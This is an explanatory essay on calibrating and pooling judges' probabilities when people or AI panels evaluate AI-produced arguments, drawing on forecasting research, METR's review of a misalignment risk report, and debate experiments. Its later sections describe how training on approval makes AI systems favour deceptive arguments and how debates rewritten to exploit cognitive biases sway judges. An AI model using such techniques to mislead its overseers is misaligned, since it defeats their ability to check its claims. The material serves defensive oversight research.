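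The collider analysis had a gap. Part of the case for safety was that the Earth has survived countless natural collisions, but observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. After correcting for it, they still found the risk to be less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so the formula needs to include the probability that the claim is true given that the argument is flawed.

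The adjustment relies on guesses for both the chance that the argument is flawed and the probability of the claim if it is. Ord and colleagues agree that accurate values are rarely available, but argue that rough ones are enough to change the conclusion. The table, which assumes that the judge would give the claim 99.9% if the argument were sound, supports this.

| Chance of a flaw | Claim 20% likely if flawed | Claim 50% likely if flawed | Claim 80% likely if flawed |
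|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 95.9% | 97.4% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 91.9% | 94.9% | 97.9% |

The guesses matter a great deal if a decision depends on whether the probability is above 99%, but none of them supports 99.9%. Even a judge who doubts the whole method should lower the stated probability substantially. If the judge thinks 99.9% and 97.4% are equally likely to be right, the average chance of error is about 1.3%, which is 13 times the stated 0.1%.

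Evidence can also narrow the guesses. Ord and colleagues use retractions as a lower bound on serious flaws in scientific papers, and cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also suggest judging separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. A judge who gives these probabilities of 98%, 98% and 99% gets about a 5% chance of a flaw, although each part looks solid. An organisation that audits AI arguments can get a better estimate by counting how many of the arguments its judges accepted as sound later turned out to be flawed.

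A second argument helps if its flaws are independent of the first one's. If each argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, both will be flawed only 0.25% of the time, which would raise the judge's probability in the example from 97.4% to about 99.8%. A second argument from the same AI system, based on the same test results, would raise it much less.

A judge's record already includes errors caused by flawed arguments, so applying this correction on top of the curve would count those errors twice. When both the correction and the curve are available for the same kind of argument, it makes more sense to use whichever gives the lower probability.

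### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A judge can reject much of an argument and still accept its conclusion, as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did in October 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued, from eight main claims, that its models' misalignment was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. (A misaligned model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.) One claim is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong capabilities. Another is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

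In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

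These positions are consistent, as an invented example shows. A reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that a developer's argument is sound, and would be 99% sure of low risk if it were. Without the argument, the reviewer would still be 90% sure, because the models seem too weak to do much harm. The overall probability is then 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.90, or about 95%. The developer's argument adds only about five points to the 90% that comes from the models' weakness.

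Doubt about whether a report would detect a higher risk matters because a reassuring report is weak evidence of safety if it would probably look reassuring even when the risk is high. If a report would look reassuring 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high, a reassuring result should multiply the odds of low risk by only about 1.2.

An approval based on a model's limited capabilities also stops being valid when a more capable model arrives. An organisation should therefore record a judge's main reason along with the probability, so that it knows when to ask again. It should also ask for a separate probability for each claim. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A single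 probability that "the report is right" would not have shown that METR judged these two claims differently.

The two reviews also drew on very different evidence. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, while the November reviewers also had extensive non-public data. A reader who sees only that both reviews called the risk low can't tell how much evidence each judgement was based on.

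### How sure to be before approving

The probability needed for approval depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a right approval gains one unit, a wrong one costs 99, and rejecting a claim gains and costs nothing. If the claim is true with probability $q$, approving it gains on average

$$q - 99(1-q) = 100q - 99,$$

which is positive only if $q$ is above 99%. More generally, the threshold is the cost of a wrong approval divided by the sum of that cost and the gain from a right one. A wrong approval that costs 9 times the gain requires 90%, and one that costs 999 times the gain requires 99.9%.

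The organisation must compare this threshold with the corrected probability. If judges say 99.5% but are right 92% of the time, each approval appears to gain half a unit on average but actually loses 7 units. With a cap of 90%, no single judge could approve a claim at these stakes. That is right when the record can't support 99%, but the organisation then needs some other source of confidence.

Using the wrong threshold can make a good correction harmful. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. In one group, people gave the probability that each blood cell was cancerous, and learned the answer for a third of the images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images with answers and 20% of those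 without. The researchers fitted a log-odds curve to each person's judgements on the images with known answers, then used it to adjust that person's judgements on the rest.

When the researchers counted any probability above 50% as a verdict of cancer, the correction raised the share of cancerous cells that people missed from between 35% and 40% to about 60%. False alarms fell from between 10% and 15% of healthy cells to about 3%. In 1,000 cells, of which 20% are cancerous, misses would rise from 70–80 to about 120 and false alarms would fall from 80–120 to about 24, so there would be fewer errors in total but more of the misses, which are more dangerous. The correction probably did this by pulling doubtful judgements towards that 20% share. Somebody who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm should flag every cell whose corrected probability is above 9%, rather than above 50%.

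### Sending a claim for a second look

An organisation can also get a second review before deciding whether to approve a claim. Suppose it sends 1,000 claims with a corrected probability of 92% to a second reviewer, who rejects 19 out of 20 false claims and accepts 9 out of 10 true ones. The reviewer accepts 828 of the 920 true claims and 4 of the 80 false ones. At the stakes above, the organisation gains 828 units and loses 396, a net gain of about 0.43 units for each of the 1,000 claims before paying for the review. Approving them all immediately would have lost an average of 7 units per claim.

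If the review costs 0.2 units, it is the best option when the corrected probability is between about 88% and 99.7%, so even a claim that really is 99% likely to be true should be reviewed. Below that range, the organisation should reject the claim outright.

This depends on the second reviewer noticing what the first judge missed. If the reviewer reads the same argument and catches only half of the false claims, the other 40 pass, and the organisation loses about 3 units per claim, so it would do better to reject all 1,000. The reviewer should work from different evidence where possible, for example by running the code instead of reading it, and shouldn't see the first judge's probability.

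Referral can also depend on how the judge became sure, which the curve does not include. An organisation could send to review every claim on which the judge jumped from near 50% to 99% in one step, or changed sides and then stopped. The New York mistakes suggest both rules, but nobody has tested them. A random sample of the other near-certain verdicts should also go to review, because a persuasive argument may show no warning signs.

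### Using confidence in training labels

When developers train an AI system on judges' verdicts, they can give some verdicts more weight than others, so an uncertain judge doesn't have to choose between approving and rejecting. UK AISI's agenda includes the idea of weighting verdicts by confidence. Developers could give less weight either to a rater's less confident choices or to raters who are badly calibrated.

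Weighting verdicts by confidence is worse than weighting them equally if the wrong verdicts get more weight on average than the right ones. Suppose a judge gives 900 verdicts at 60%, of which 80% are right, and 100 verdicts at 99%, of which only half are right because those arguments were unusually misleading. With equal weights, 23% of the training signal is wrong, compared with 37% if the weights follow log-odds. But if 95 of the 100 verdicts at 99% were right, weighting by log-odds would reduce the wrong share from 18.5% to about 12%.

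Recalibration can't fix the bad case, because with $b = 0$ the curve multiplies every log-odds weight by the same number and leaves the relative weights unchanged. A cap at 90% lowers the wrong share from 37% to 31%, which is still worse than equal weights. Before weighting by confidence, developers should use claims with known answers to check that judges are right more often when they are more confident. They should check each kind of output separately, because a misleading kind could get a large weight even if confidence tracks accuracy overall.

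Giving less weight to badly calibrated raters can also backfire, because some of them may be very good at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. It's better to correct their stated probabilities and keep their verdicts.

Another approach uses the corrected probability as the label, which machine-learning researchers call a soft label. Under the usual training objective, a label of 91% stops changing the model's prediction once it reaches 91%, while a label of "true" keeps moving it towards certainty. Recalibration matters here, unlike with log-odds weights, because a model trained on uncorrected labels of 99% learns the judge's overconfidence.

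*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) found that models trained on soft labels, which record the spread of several people's answers, were better at recognising which examples people disagreed about than models trained on the majority answer. Part of the benefit of soft labels in earlier studies may have come from correcting wrong labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated out this effect using images of handwritten digits. Soft labels from people still improved accuracy, but their larger benefit was better calibration on difficult images.

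Epping and colleagues also trained image-recognition models on the labels from their experiment. When 20% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, models trained on averaged probabilities missed fewer cancerous cells than models trained on averaged yes-or-no votes. But models trained on probabilities that the researchers had corrected person by person and then averaged had the worst calibration. Correcting the probabilities again after averaging produced the best-calibrated models and, in that group, the fewest misses.

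## Combining several judges: when to push the pooled probability outward or inward

If no single judge's record supports 99%, an organisation can ask several judges and pool their probabilities. A plain average is often too cautious, because judges with separate evidence can together justify more confidence than any of them alone. But when they have all read the same AI argument, their agreement may show only that the argument is persuasive. The organisation therefore has to decide whether to move the pooled probability away from 50% (extremizing) or back towards it (de-extremizing).

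### Why averages are often too cautious

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) gives two reasons why averaged probabilities tend to be too moderate. One is random error near the ends of the scale. Suppose three judges should all say 99%, but one mistakenly says 90% and another 99.9%, while the third says 99%. The two errors are about equally large in log-odds, but the first lowers the probability by nine points and the second raises it by less than one, so the average is 96.3%. Taking the median or averaging the log-odds largely avoids the problem, since both give about 99%.

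The other cause affects the median and the average log-odds too. Each judge allows for not knowing everything, and averaging keeps that allowance even when the judges together know a lot. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is unknown, with every value equally likely. Two experts each see a different flip, both flips land heads, and each expert gives a 2/3 chance of heads next time. Their average is 2/3, but someone who had seen both flips would say 3/4. If the experts had watched the same flip, 2/3 would be right. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) generalises from such cases, recommending averaging when the evidence overlaps heavily and something closer to adding when it is separate. We can't choose between these methods from the experts' estimates alone, because the estimates are the same in both cases.

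Averages are also too close to 50% when one judge knows more than another. If a well-calibrated judge says 90% and a second judge, who understood nothing, says 50%, the average is 70%, but the right answer is 90%. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, credit Hora (2004) and Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) with showing that averages of probabilities are underconfident in general. But that result applies to well-calibrated judges. When the judges are overconfident, averaging may cancel some of their overconfidence, and extremizing would bring it back.

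### The pooling formula

Let $p_1,\dots,p_n$ be the probabilities that $n$ judges give to a claim, and let $P$ be the pooled probability. Then

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = k\times\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

With $k=1$, this averages the log-odds. A $k$ above 1 extremizes, and a $k$ between 0 and 1 de-extremizes. The arithmetic is the same as for correcting a single judge, with $k$ as the slope. Setting $k=n$ adds up the judges' log-odds, which is correct when the claim starts at even odds and each judge is well calibrated and has entirely separate evidence about whether the claim is true.

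In the coin example, moving from 2/3 to 3/4 corresponds to a $k$ of about 1.6. This is below 2, even though the experts saw different flips, because the next flip would be uncertain even to someone who knew the coin's exact bias. Many forecasts have this uncertainty, but claims about what a story says or whether code runs usually don't, so a value of $k$ that works for forecasts may be wrong for judging AI arguments.

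The formula also assumes that true and false claims are equally common. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) shows what goes wrong otherwise. If it rains on 20% of days and forecasters give an average of 30% for tomorrow, their evidence points towards rain. The pooled forecast should therefore rise, although the usual formula would lower it. The remedy is to measure everything from the base rate. If $L_0$ is the log-odds of the base rate and $\bar{L}$ is the judges' average log-odds, the pooled log-odds are

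$$L_0 + k(\bar{L}-L_0).$$

Suppose 80% of an AI system's claims are true, and judges who know this give one of them an average probability of 70% because they have found evidence against it. With $k=2$, the corrected formula gives 58%. The usual formula gives 84%, so an organisation that mistakenly used it would become more confident in the claim after its judges found evidence against it.

### What forecasting data show

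Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, proposed pooling with a single adjustable number, the $k$ above, and used a data set with more than 1,300 experts. Fitting only one number makes it harder to mistake chance patterns in past data for real ones. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that people usually choose the amount of extremizing that would have worked best on past forecasts, so there is no standard value of $k$ to copy.

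*Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner et al., 2014) reports the largest gain. The study compared recalibrating forecasts before averaging them with recalibrating afterward, and averaging probabilities with averaging log-odds. The best of the simpler methods recalibrated each person's forecasts, then averaged the log-odds. Its Brier score was 26.7% better than a simple average's, and it did better on 86% of the problems. A more complex version that also modelled differences between people improved the score by 28.2% but did better on only 85% of the problems. Since the best method changes several things at once, we can't attribute the whole gain to extremizing.

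If every judge gets the same linear correction, applying it before or after averaging the log-odds gives the same result. The order matters when judges need different corrections, because averaging mixes their errors together. When fitting the correction, the organisation can measure individual overconfidence from single verdicts, but it needs pooled verdicts to measure how much evidence the judges' agreement provides.

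The gains are much smaller when the forecasters share their evidence. Lichtendahl and colleagues pooled three statistical models that predicted loan defaults, each trained on the same records of about a million loans. Their best method improved the logarithmic score by less than 1% over a simple average. The improvement was 1.4% on a second data set, about faulty used cars. The method's weights on the three models added up to 1.06 for the loans and 1.08 for the cars, where a sum of 1 means a weighted average with no extra push.

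*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, tested several methods on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. An amount of extremizing derived from theory did about as well as a constant amount tuned on the same data. The theory assumes that each extra forecast adds less information than the one before. This result is encouraging for organisations with too few past cases to tune on, but it may not apply to judges who receive a transcript, because they often can't look for their own evidence as Metaculus forecasters can.

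There is also a theoretical argument for extremizing. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves that, on any non-trivial problem, a small push outward is more likely to improve the pooled forecast than to worsen it. The proof assumes that forecasters are well calibrated and have partly different information. Human judges of AI arguments may meet neither condition when their probabilities are near 0 or 1.

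### Three judges who all say 90%

Suppose three well-calibrated judges each give a claim a 90% probability, starting from even odds. If they have separate evidence, the odds multiply to 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, which is about 99.9%. If they all have the same evidence, the pooled probability is still 90%, because the second and third judges add no new information.

Now suppose that the judges have separate evidence but also relied on one shared argument. There is a 10% chance that a flaw in this argument has misled all three, in which case their verdicts are worthless and the claim is back at even odds. The probability that the claim is true is then

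$$0.9\times0.999+0.1\times0.5\approx0.95.$$

A hundred judges who relied on that argument could not raise this figure above 95%. The table gives the result for other chances of a shared flaw, and for judges who say 99%. The 90% and 99% figures do not already allow for the flaw.

| Chance that a shared flaw misled everyone | Pooled probability, three judges at 90% | Implied k | Pooled probability, three judges at 99% | Implied k |
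|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% | 3.0 | 99.9999% | 3.0 |
| 2% | 98.9% | 2.0 | 99.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 94.9% | 1.3 | 95.0% | 0.6 |
| 20% | 89.9% | 1.0 | 90.0% | 0.5 |

If the chance of a shared flaw is 10%, the organisation should extremize when the judges say 90% and de-extremize when they say 99%, so no single $k$ is right for both. A value fitted to panels that mostly say 80% or 90% will tend to be too high for panels that say 99%, whose verdicts an organisation is most likely to act on. The organisation therefore needs a cap on the pooled probability as well as a value of $k$.

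### When to move the pooled probability inward

Even well-calibrated judges can produce an average that is too extreme, as an example from Lichtendahl and colleagues shows. Two judges predict whether the next loan from some group will default, starting from the assumption that every default rate is equally likely. Each has seen two past loans. The first judge saw two defaults and says 75%. The second saw one default and one repayment, and says 50%. Their average is 62.5%.

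If the judges saw four different loans, three of the four defaulted and the right answer is 67%, so the organisation should extremize. But if one loan was seen by both judges, it must have been a default, because the first judge saw only defaults. Then there were only three loans, two of which defaulted, and the right answer is 60%. The average was too high because it counted the shared default twice.

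Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2022) report in the published version of this work, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, that their method moved the average inward in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set. Inward moves were much more common when some forecasts were above the base rate and others below it. An organisation should therefore be wary of extremizing when its judges are split in this way. If two judges say 95% and one says 30%, averaging their log-odds already gives 84%, and the organisation should find out what the third judge noticed before adjusting that number in either direction.

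Correlation between the judges shows how much their evidence overlaps. In Lichtendahl and colleagues' model, $n$ equally good judges whose information has correlation $\rho$ get weights that add up to

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

The same expression gives the right $k$ for log-odds if each judge is well calibrated, the judges' random errors are normally distributed, and $\rho$ is the correlation between those errors. In that case, $k$ equals $n$ when the errors are independent and 1 when they are identical. If the judges are overconfident, the right $k$ is this value times the slope that corrects each judge's log-odds. The last column of the next table uses a slope of 0.5, which turns a single judge's 99% into 91%.

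| Correlation between judges' errors | k for three calibrated judges | k for nine calibrated judges | k for three judges with slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Without a correction for overconfidence, the pooled probability from three such judges needs to be pushed inward once their errors are moderately correlated. At a correlation of 0.7, going from three judges to nine hardly changes $k$, so the organisation would learn very little from paying for six more.

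### When all the judges read the same argument

The usual case for extremizing is weak for a panel that reads a single AI argument. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* finds that extremizing is likely to help when the best-informed forecaster knows much less than the group as a whole. But a judge who has read the whole transcript carefully may know nearly as much as the panel. Lichtendahl and colleagues cite a similar finding from the forecasting tournament, where extremizing did little for the elite teams because their members already shared what they knew.

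Judges who read the same transcript differ in background knowledge, in what they notice, and in how they turn a belief into a number. Pooling averages out the random part of these differences, which is a good reason to use several judges and average their log-odds. But it doesn't justify a $k$ much above 1, because all the judges read the same misleading quotations, and none of them is shown decisive evidence that the opponent failed to mention.

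An organisation can give its judges more separate evidence. One judge could read a debate, a second could question a consultant, and a third could run the code or check the source. Judges could also read different debates about the same claim, although debaters that are copies of one model may well repeat the same points. The organisation would still need to measure how much these steps reduce the correlation between judges' errors, because judges who use different procedures can share a misconception.

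### Human panels in Carro and colleagues' experiment

Carro and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on panels of people who judge AI debates. Each of their 507 participants took part in one of five procedures. The researchers roughly balanced participants whose general belief about a topic was right against those whose belief was wrong, for example about whether anyone had ever developed supersonic aircraft. Some groups began below 50% because the false statements were consistent with the wrong beliefs.

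For the two discussion procedures, "before" in the table means after reading the debate but before the discussion. Confidence is the average rating on the scale from 0 to 100.

| Procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 |
| Debate, then a question about a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53.1 | 57.1 |
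| Discussion among people | 63.0% | 62.2% | 65.8 | 71.1 |
| Discussion between one person and two AI models | 54.3% | 57.1% | 71.1 | 76.1 |
| Majority vote of three people, before and after a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | 58.2 | 67.5 |
| Confidence-weighted vote of the same three | 45.8% | 65.3% | 58.2 | 67.5 |

Consultancy raised confidence by 16 points without making people more accurate. About as many people gave up a right answer (22.5%) as corrected a wrong one (20.0%). In debate, 20.7% corrected a wrong answer and only 4.3% gave up a right one, and the improvement in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.028). But the debate condition had only 92 people, and their final accuracy of 57.6% could differ from 50% by chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate corrects false beliefs than that it makes people reliable judges.

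The researchers calculated the results of the two voting procedures from individual answers given in three of the other procedures, rather than running separate experiments. They formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and worked out how each group would have voted. The rise from 45.8% to 65.3% under weighted voting is therefore a change within the same groups from before to after a debate, and most of it comes from reading the debate. Individuals in those three procedures were right about 59% of the time after the debate, so pooling added only a few points.

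Weighting the votes by confidence added even less. After the debate, weighted voting got 47 of the 72 groups right, and simple majority voting got 45. Weighted voting was also two groups ahead before the debate, so both methods gained 14 groups. The difference was small partly because one judge outvotes two others only if that judge's rating exceeds their combined ratings, for example 90 against 40 and 45.

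If three people are each right 59% of the time and make independent errors, their majority verdict will be right about 63% of the time, which is close to the observed 62.5%. But with only 72 groups, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so we can't tell whether the errors were independent. Even if all three people had always made the same mistakes, the groups would have been right 59% of the time, which is well within that margin. The researchers combined votes rather than probabilities, so their results don't give a value for $k$.

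After groups of two to four people talked in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator, their confidence rose by five points, but their accuracy stayed almost the same. Talking with two AI models, each assigned to defend one of the statements, also raised confidence by five points, and the small rise in accuracy could easily be chance. An organisation should therefore collect judges' probabilities before they talk to each other, because discussion is likely to make the numbers both more extreme and more alike. Applying a $k$ fitted to independent verdicts would then make the overconfidence worse.

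### Panels of AI judges

Some oversight procedures use AI judges, which researchers can test in much larger numbers than human judges. Carro and colleagues ran panels of three and seven AI judges on the same debates and told each judge to hold either the right or the wrong general belief. In the like-minded panels, every judge was a copy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The judges first answered alone, then exchanged arguments for three rounds.

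In the three-judge panels, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Minority judges who had been told to hold the right belief abandoned the right answer 25.8% of the time, even though they were more confident than minority judges told to hold the wrong belief, who switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time.

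That last difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. It was reversed in panels that mixed five models with different invented personalities. In the mixed panels of seven, correct minorities adopted the majority's view 11.1% of the time and mistaken ones 27.8%. Discussion raised the accuracy of these panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, but it didn't help the like-minded panels. Since the mixed panels varied both model and personality, the experiment can't show which kind of diversity helped. This part of the analysis also covered only models, so it doesn't show whether correct human minorities give in to the majority.

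Requiring a consensus lowered the accuracy of the like-minded panels from 49.0% to 44.0%. But the researchers counted panels that failed to agree as wrong, and those panels made up 4.1% of the total, which could account for most of the fall. In real oversight, a panel's failure to agree is useful because it shows that the claim needs more investigation.

Weighting by confidence is risky when judges share a false belief. Among the AI judges told to hold the wrong belief, higher confidence after the debate was associated with wrong answers, because they were most confident when their answer matched what they had been told. A weighted vote would therefore give the most weight to the answers most likely to be wrong. These judges' beliefs were assigned, but people who share a misconception could plausibly behave the same way.

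Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of AI judges contains. Nine models from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people on each question. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. Using the same expression as the one above for $k$, Kohli calculated that

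$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.39}\approx2.2,$$

so nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. At that correlation, no number of additional models could raise the figure above 2.6.

All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those. An organisation that treated the nine votes as independent would have expected them to be wrong on only about 0.02%. Ambiguous questions don't explain the gap, because the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent ones even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

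Using models from different companies did little to make their errors less similar. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from two different companies, and the errors of models from the same company were only slightly more alike than average. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes also barely helped. The best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even when its weights were set using the right answers.

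Asking one model several times is worse, because its errors tend to repeat. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had single models judge the same pairs of answers repeatedly and found that each model's errors had correlations of 0.66 to 0.97. At those correlations, three votes are equivalent to 1.0 to 1.3 independent ones. Predictions of the accuracy of these panels of repeated votes were typically off by eight or nine percentage points when they assumed independence, and by less than one when they allowed for the correlation. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

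Human panels may well have less correlated errors than AI panels. Kohli estimates that ten people answering the language questions were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, about twice as many as the nine models. But those people were reading short sentences that weren't written to persuade them. Judges who all read one side's best argument have an additional reason to make the same mistake, so their errors could be more correlated. The AI panels show how badly unanimity can mislead when errors overlap, but the correlations among human judges need to be measured separately.

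### Choosing k from test data

When judges read the same argument, the safest starting point is $k=1$, applied after each judge's own correction. An organisation can then use test claims with known answers to decide whether to change $k$. The test panels should have as many judges as the real ones and read the same kind of material. Judges should give their probabilities without consulting each other. Each claim counts once, however many people judged it.

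In the simplest case, half the test claims are true and every panel's average log-odds correspond to 90% confidence in one answer or the other. If the panels' preferred answers are right in a share $c$ of claims, the best value is

$$k=\frac{\ln\bigl(c/(1-c)\bigr)}{\ln 9}.$$

The next table applies this to 100 claims. Its ranges come from the Wilson interval for the panels' accuracy.

| Panels right out of 100 | Best estimate of k | 95% range | k to use |
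|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.8 | 0.5–1.0 | 0.8 |
| 90 | 1.0 | 0.7–1.3 | 1 |
| 95 | 1.3 | 0.9–1.7 | 1 |
| 98 | 1.8 | 1.2–2.4 | 1.2 |

The last column gives the best estimate if it is below 1. If the best estimate is above 1, the column gives the lower end of the range, or 1 if the range includes 1. This rule is deliberately lopsided because extremizing too little sends some true claims to another reviewer, whereas extremizing too much leads the organisation to act on false ones. An organisation for which delays do more harm than wrong approvals could reasonably choose a less cautious rule.

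Real panels won't all average 90%, so the full procedure is as follows.

1. **Correct each judge first.** Use the judge's own curve if the record is long enough. Otherwise leave the probabilities alone, and the fitted $k$ will include a correction for the judges' average overconfidence.
2. **Fit one number.** For each claim, calculate how far the judges' average log-odds lie from the log-odds of the base rate. Standard logistic regression software can then estimate $k$, with the base rate's log-odds as a fixed starting value and no other constant.
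3. **Test it on other claims.** Compare the fitted $k$ with $k=1$ on claims that played no part in the fitting, using the logarithmic score. If the fitted value doesn't do better, keep 1 unless the estimate was below 1.
4. **Look at unanimous mistakes.** If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three should be wrong together on about 1 claim in 1,000. Six such claims in a test of 300 would be strong evidence that they share a weakness, and somebody should read those six arguments.
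5. **Cap the result.** Count the errors among panels whose pooled probability was above 95%, and don't let the pooled probability exceed what that record supports. It takes 59 such panels without an error to support even 95%.

The cap matters most when the judges all agree and are nearly certain. With $k=1.2$, three judges who all say 99% produce a pooled probability of 99.6%, but a 2% chance that a shared flaw misled them all is enough to rule out a pooled probability above 99%. A test of 100 claims would probably include only a couple with such a flaw, and those might not be the claims the judges were most confident about.

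The organisation should refit $k$ whenever it changes the number of judges, lets them talk before they answer, or gives them a different kind of material. A value fitted to judges who each questioned their own consultant would be too high for judges who all read the same transcript.

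## What changes when the arguments are chosen or trained to persuade

An organisation that fits a correction curve, a cap or a value of $k$ assumes that future arguments will resemble the ones in its test. This assumption is usually reasonable for rain forecasts but much less safe for AI arguments, because developers often train AI systems on judges' verdicts. Such training makes a system produce more of whatever judges accepted, including false arguments. A judge can therefore be wrong far more often without becoming any less careful.

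### How the mix of arguments changes the error rate

The 1977 experiments on certainty show how large this effect can be. When people gave odds of 50 to 1 or more, 8.9% of their answers to ordinary questions were wrong, compared with 73.9% of their answers to deceptive ones. If deceptive questions make up a share $s$ of the confident answers, the overall error rate is

$$0.739\,s + 0.089\,(1-s).$$

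| Deceptive share of confident answers | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 90% | 67% |

Suppose an organisation measured its judges when 10% of the cases were deceptive and learned to correct a stated 98% (odds of about 50 to 1) to 85%. If the share of deceptive cases then rose to half, those verdicts would be right only 59% of the time. The judges might sound just as sure as before, so the organisation could not detect the change from their manner or their stated probabilities.

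Selecting the arguments that a judge accepts can quickly raise the share that are deceptive. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 arguments for false claims, of which 50 are deceptive. A judge accepts 70% of the deceptive arguments and 10% of the others, or 35 deceptive arguments and 95 others. If the developers train the system until its arguments resemble these 130, 27% of its new arguments for false claims will be deceptive, up from 5%. If the judge's acceptance rates stay the same, each further round multiplies the odds that an argument is deceptive by seven.

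| Rounds of training | Deceptive share of the false arguments | False arguments the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 13% |
| 1 | 27% | 26% |
| 2 | 72% | 53% |
| 3 | 95% | 67% |

The judge behaves the same way in every row. Real training is more complicated, and this example leaves out arguments for true claims, which also win approval. If the system can easily find the right answer, training on approval will mostly teach it to do so. The danger is greatest on tasks where it is easier to find a convincing wrong answer than the right one.

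An advocate can select persuasive arguments without being trained to persuade. If one draft in 20 is deceptive, an advocate who writes 16 drafts has a 56% chance of having at least one deceptive draft to choose from. Khan and colleagues' debaters chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts, but their judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Both sides could choose their best draft, and this apparently helped the side with the right answer more. It is unclear whether that still holds when an advocate exploits the judge's weaknesses.

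### Debates rewritten to sway the judge

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI-written debate about a detective story. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges saw only the debate and earned a small bonus for identifying the culprit.

In most of the debates, the researchers had a language model rewrite one side's arguments and rebuttals to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. Some rewritten versions kept returning to the facts stated at the start, some contained logical fallacies, some used professional-sounding jargon, and some were longer and included an extra supporting reason. The rewritten side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

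On average, rewriting one side's case moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Rewriting had no visible benefit for the first speaker, so the whole shift came from debates in which the second speaker's case was rewritten. People chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time in unaltered debates, 66.9% when the first speaker's case was rewritten, and 49.7% when the second speaker's was.

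The researchers also screened the rewritten debates with six AI models, keeping a debate only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of selected arguments, and typical jargon or padding may have a smaller effect. A selected sample is arguably more relevant to oversight, because training also selects for persuasive arguments. A system trained on thousands of human verdicts, or one that adapted its arguments to each judge, might well have a larger effect.

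There was no sign that the most confident verdicts were more reliable. The 107 judges who chose one of the two highest confidence ratings on a seven-point scale were right less than half the time, compared with about 52% for judges overall. With so few judges, chance could shift the confident group's accuracy by nine or ten percentage points, and a rating of 7 is not a stated probability. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, where nobody had rewritten the arguments to exploit biases, judges were right 75% of the time at their most confident. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the contrast to the rewriting.

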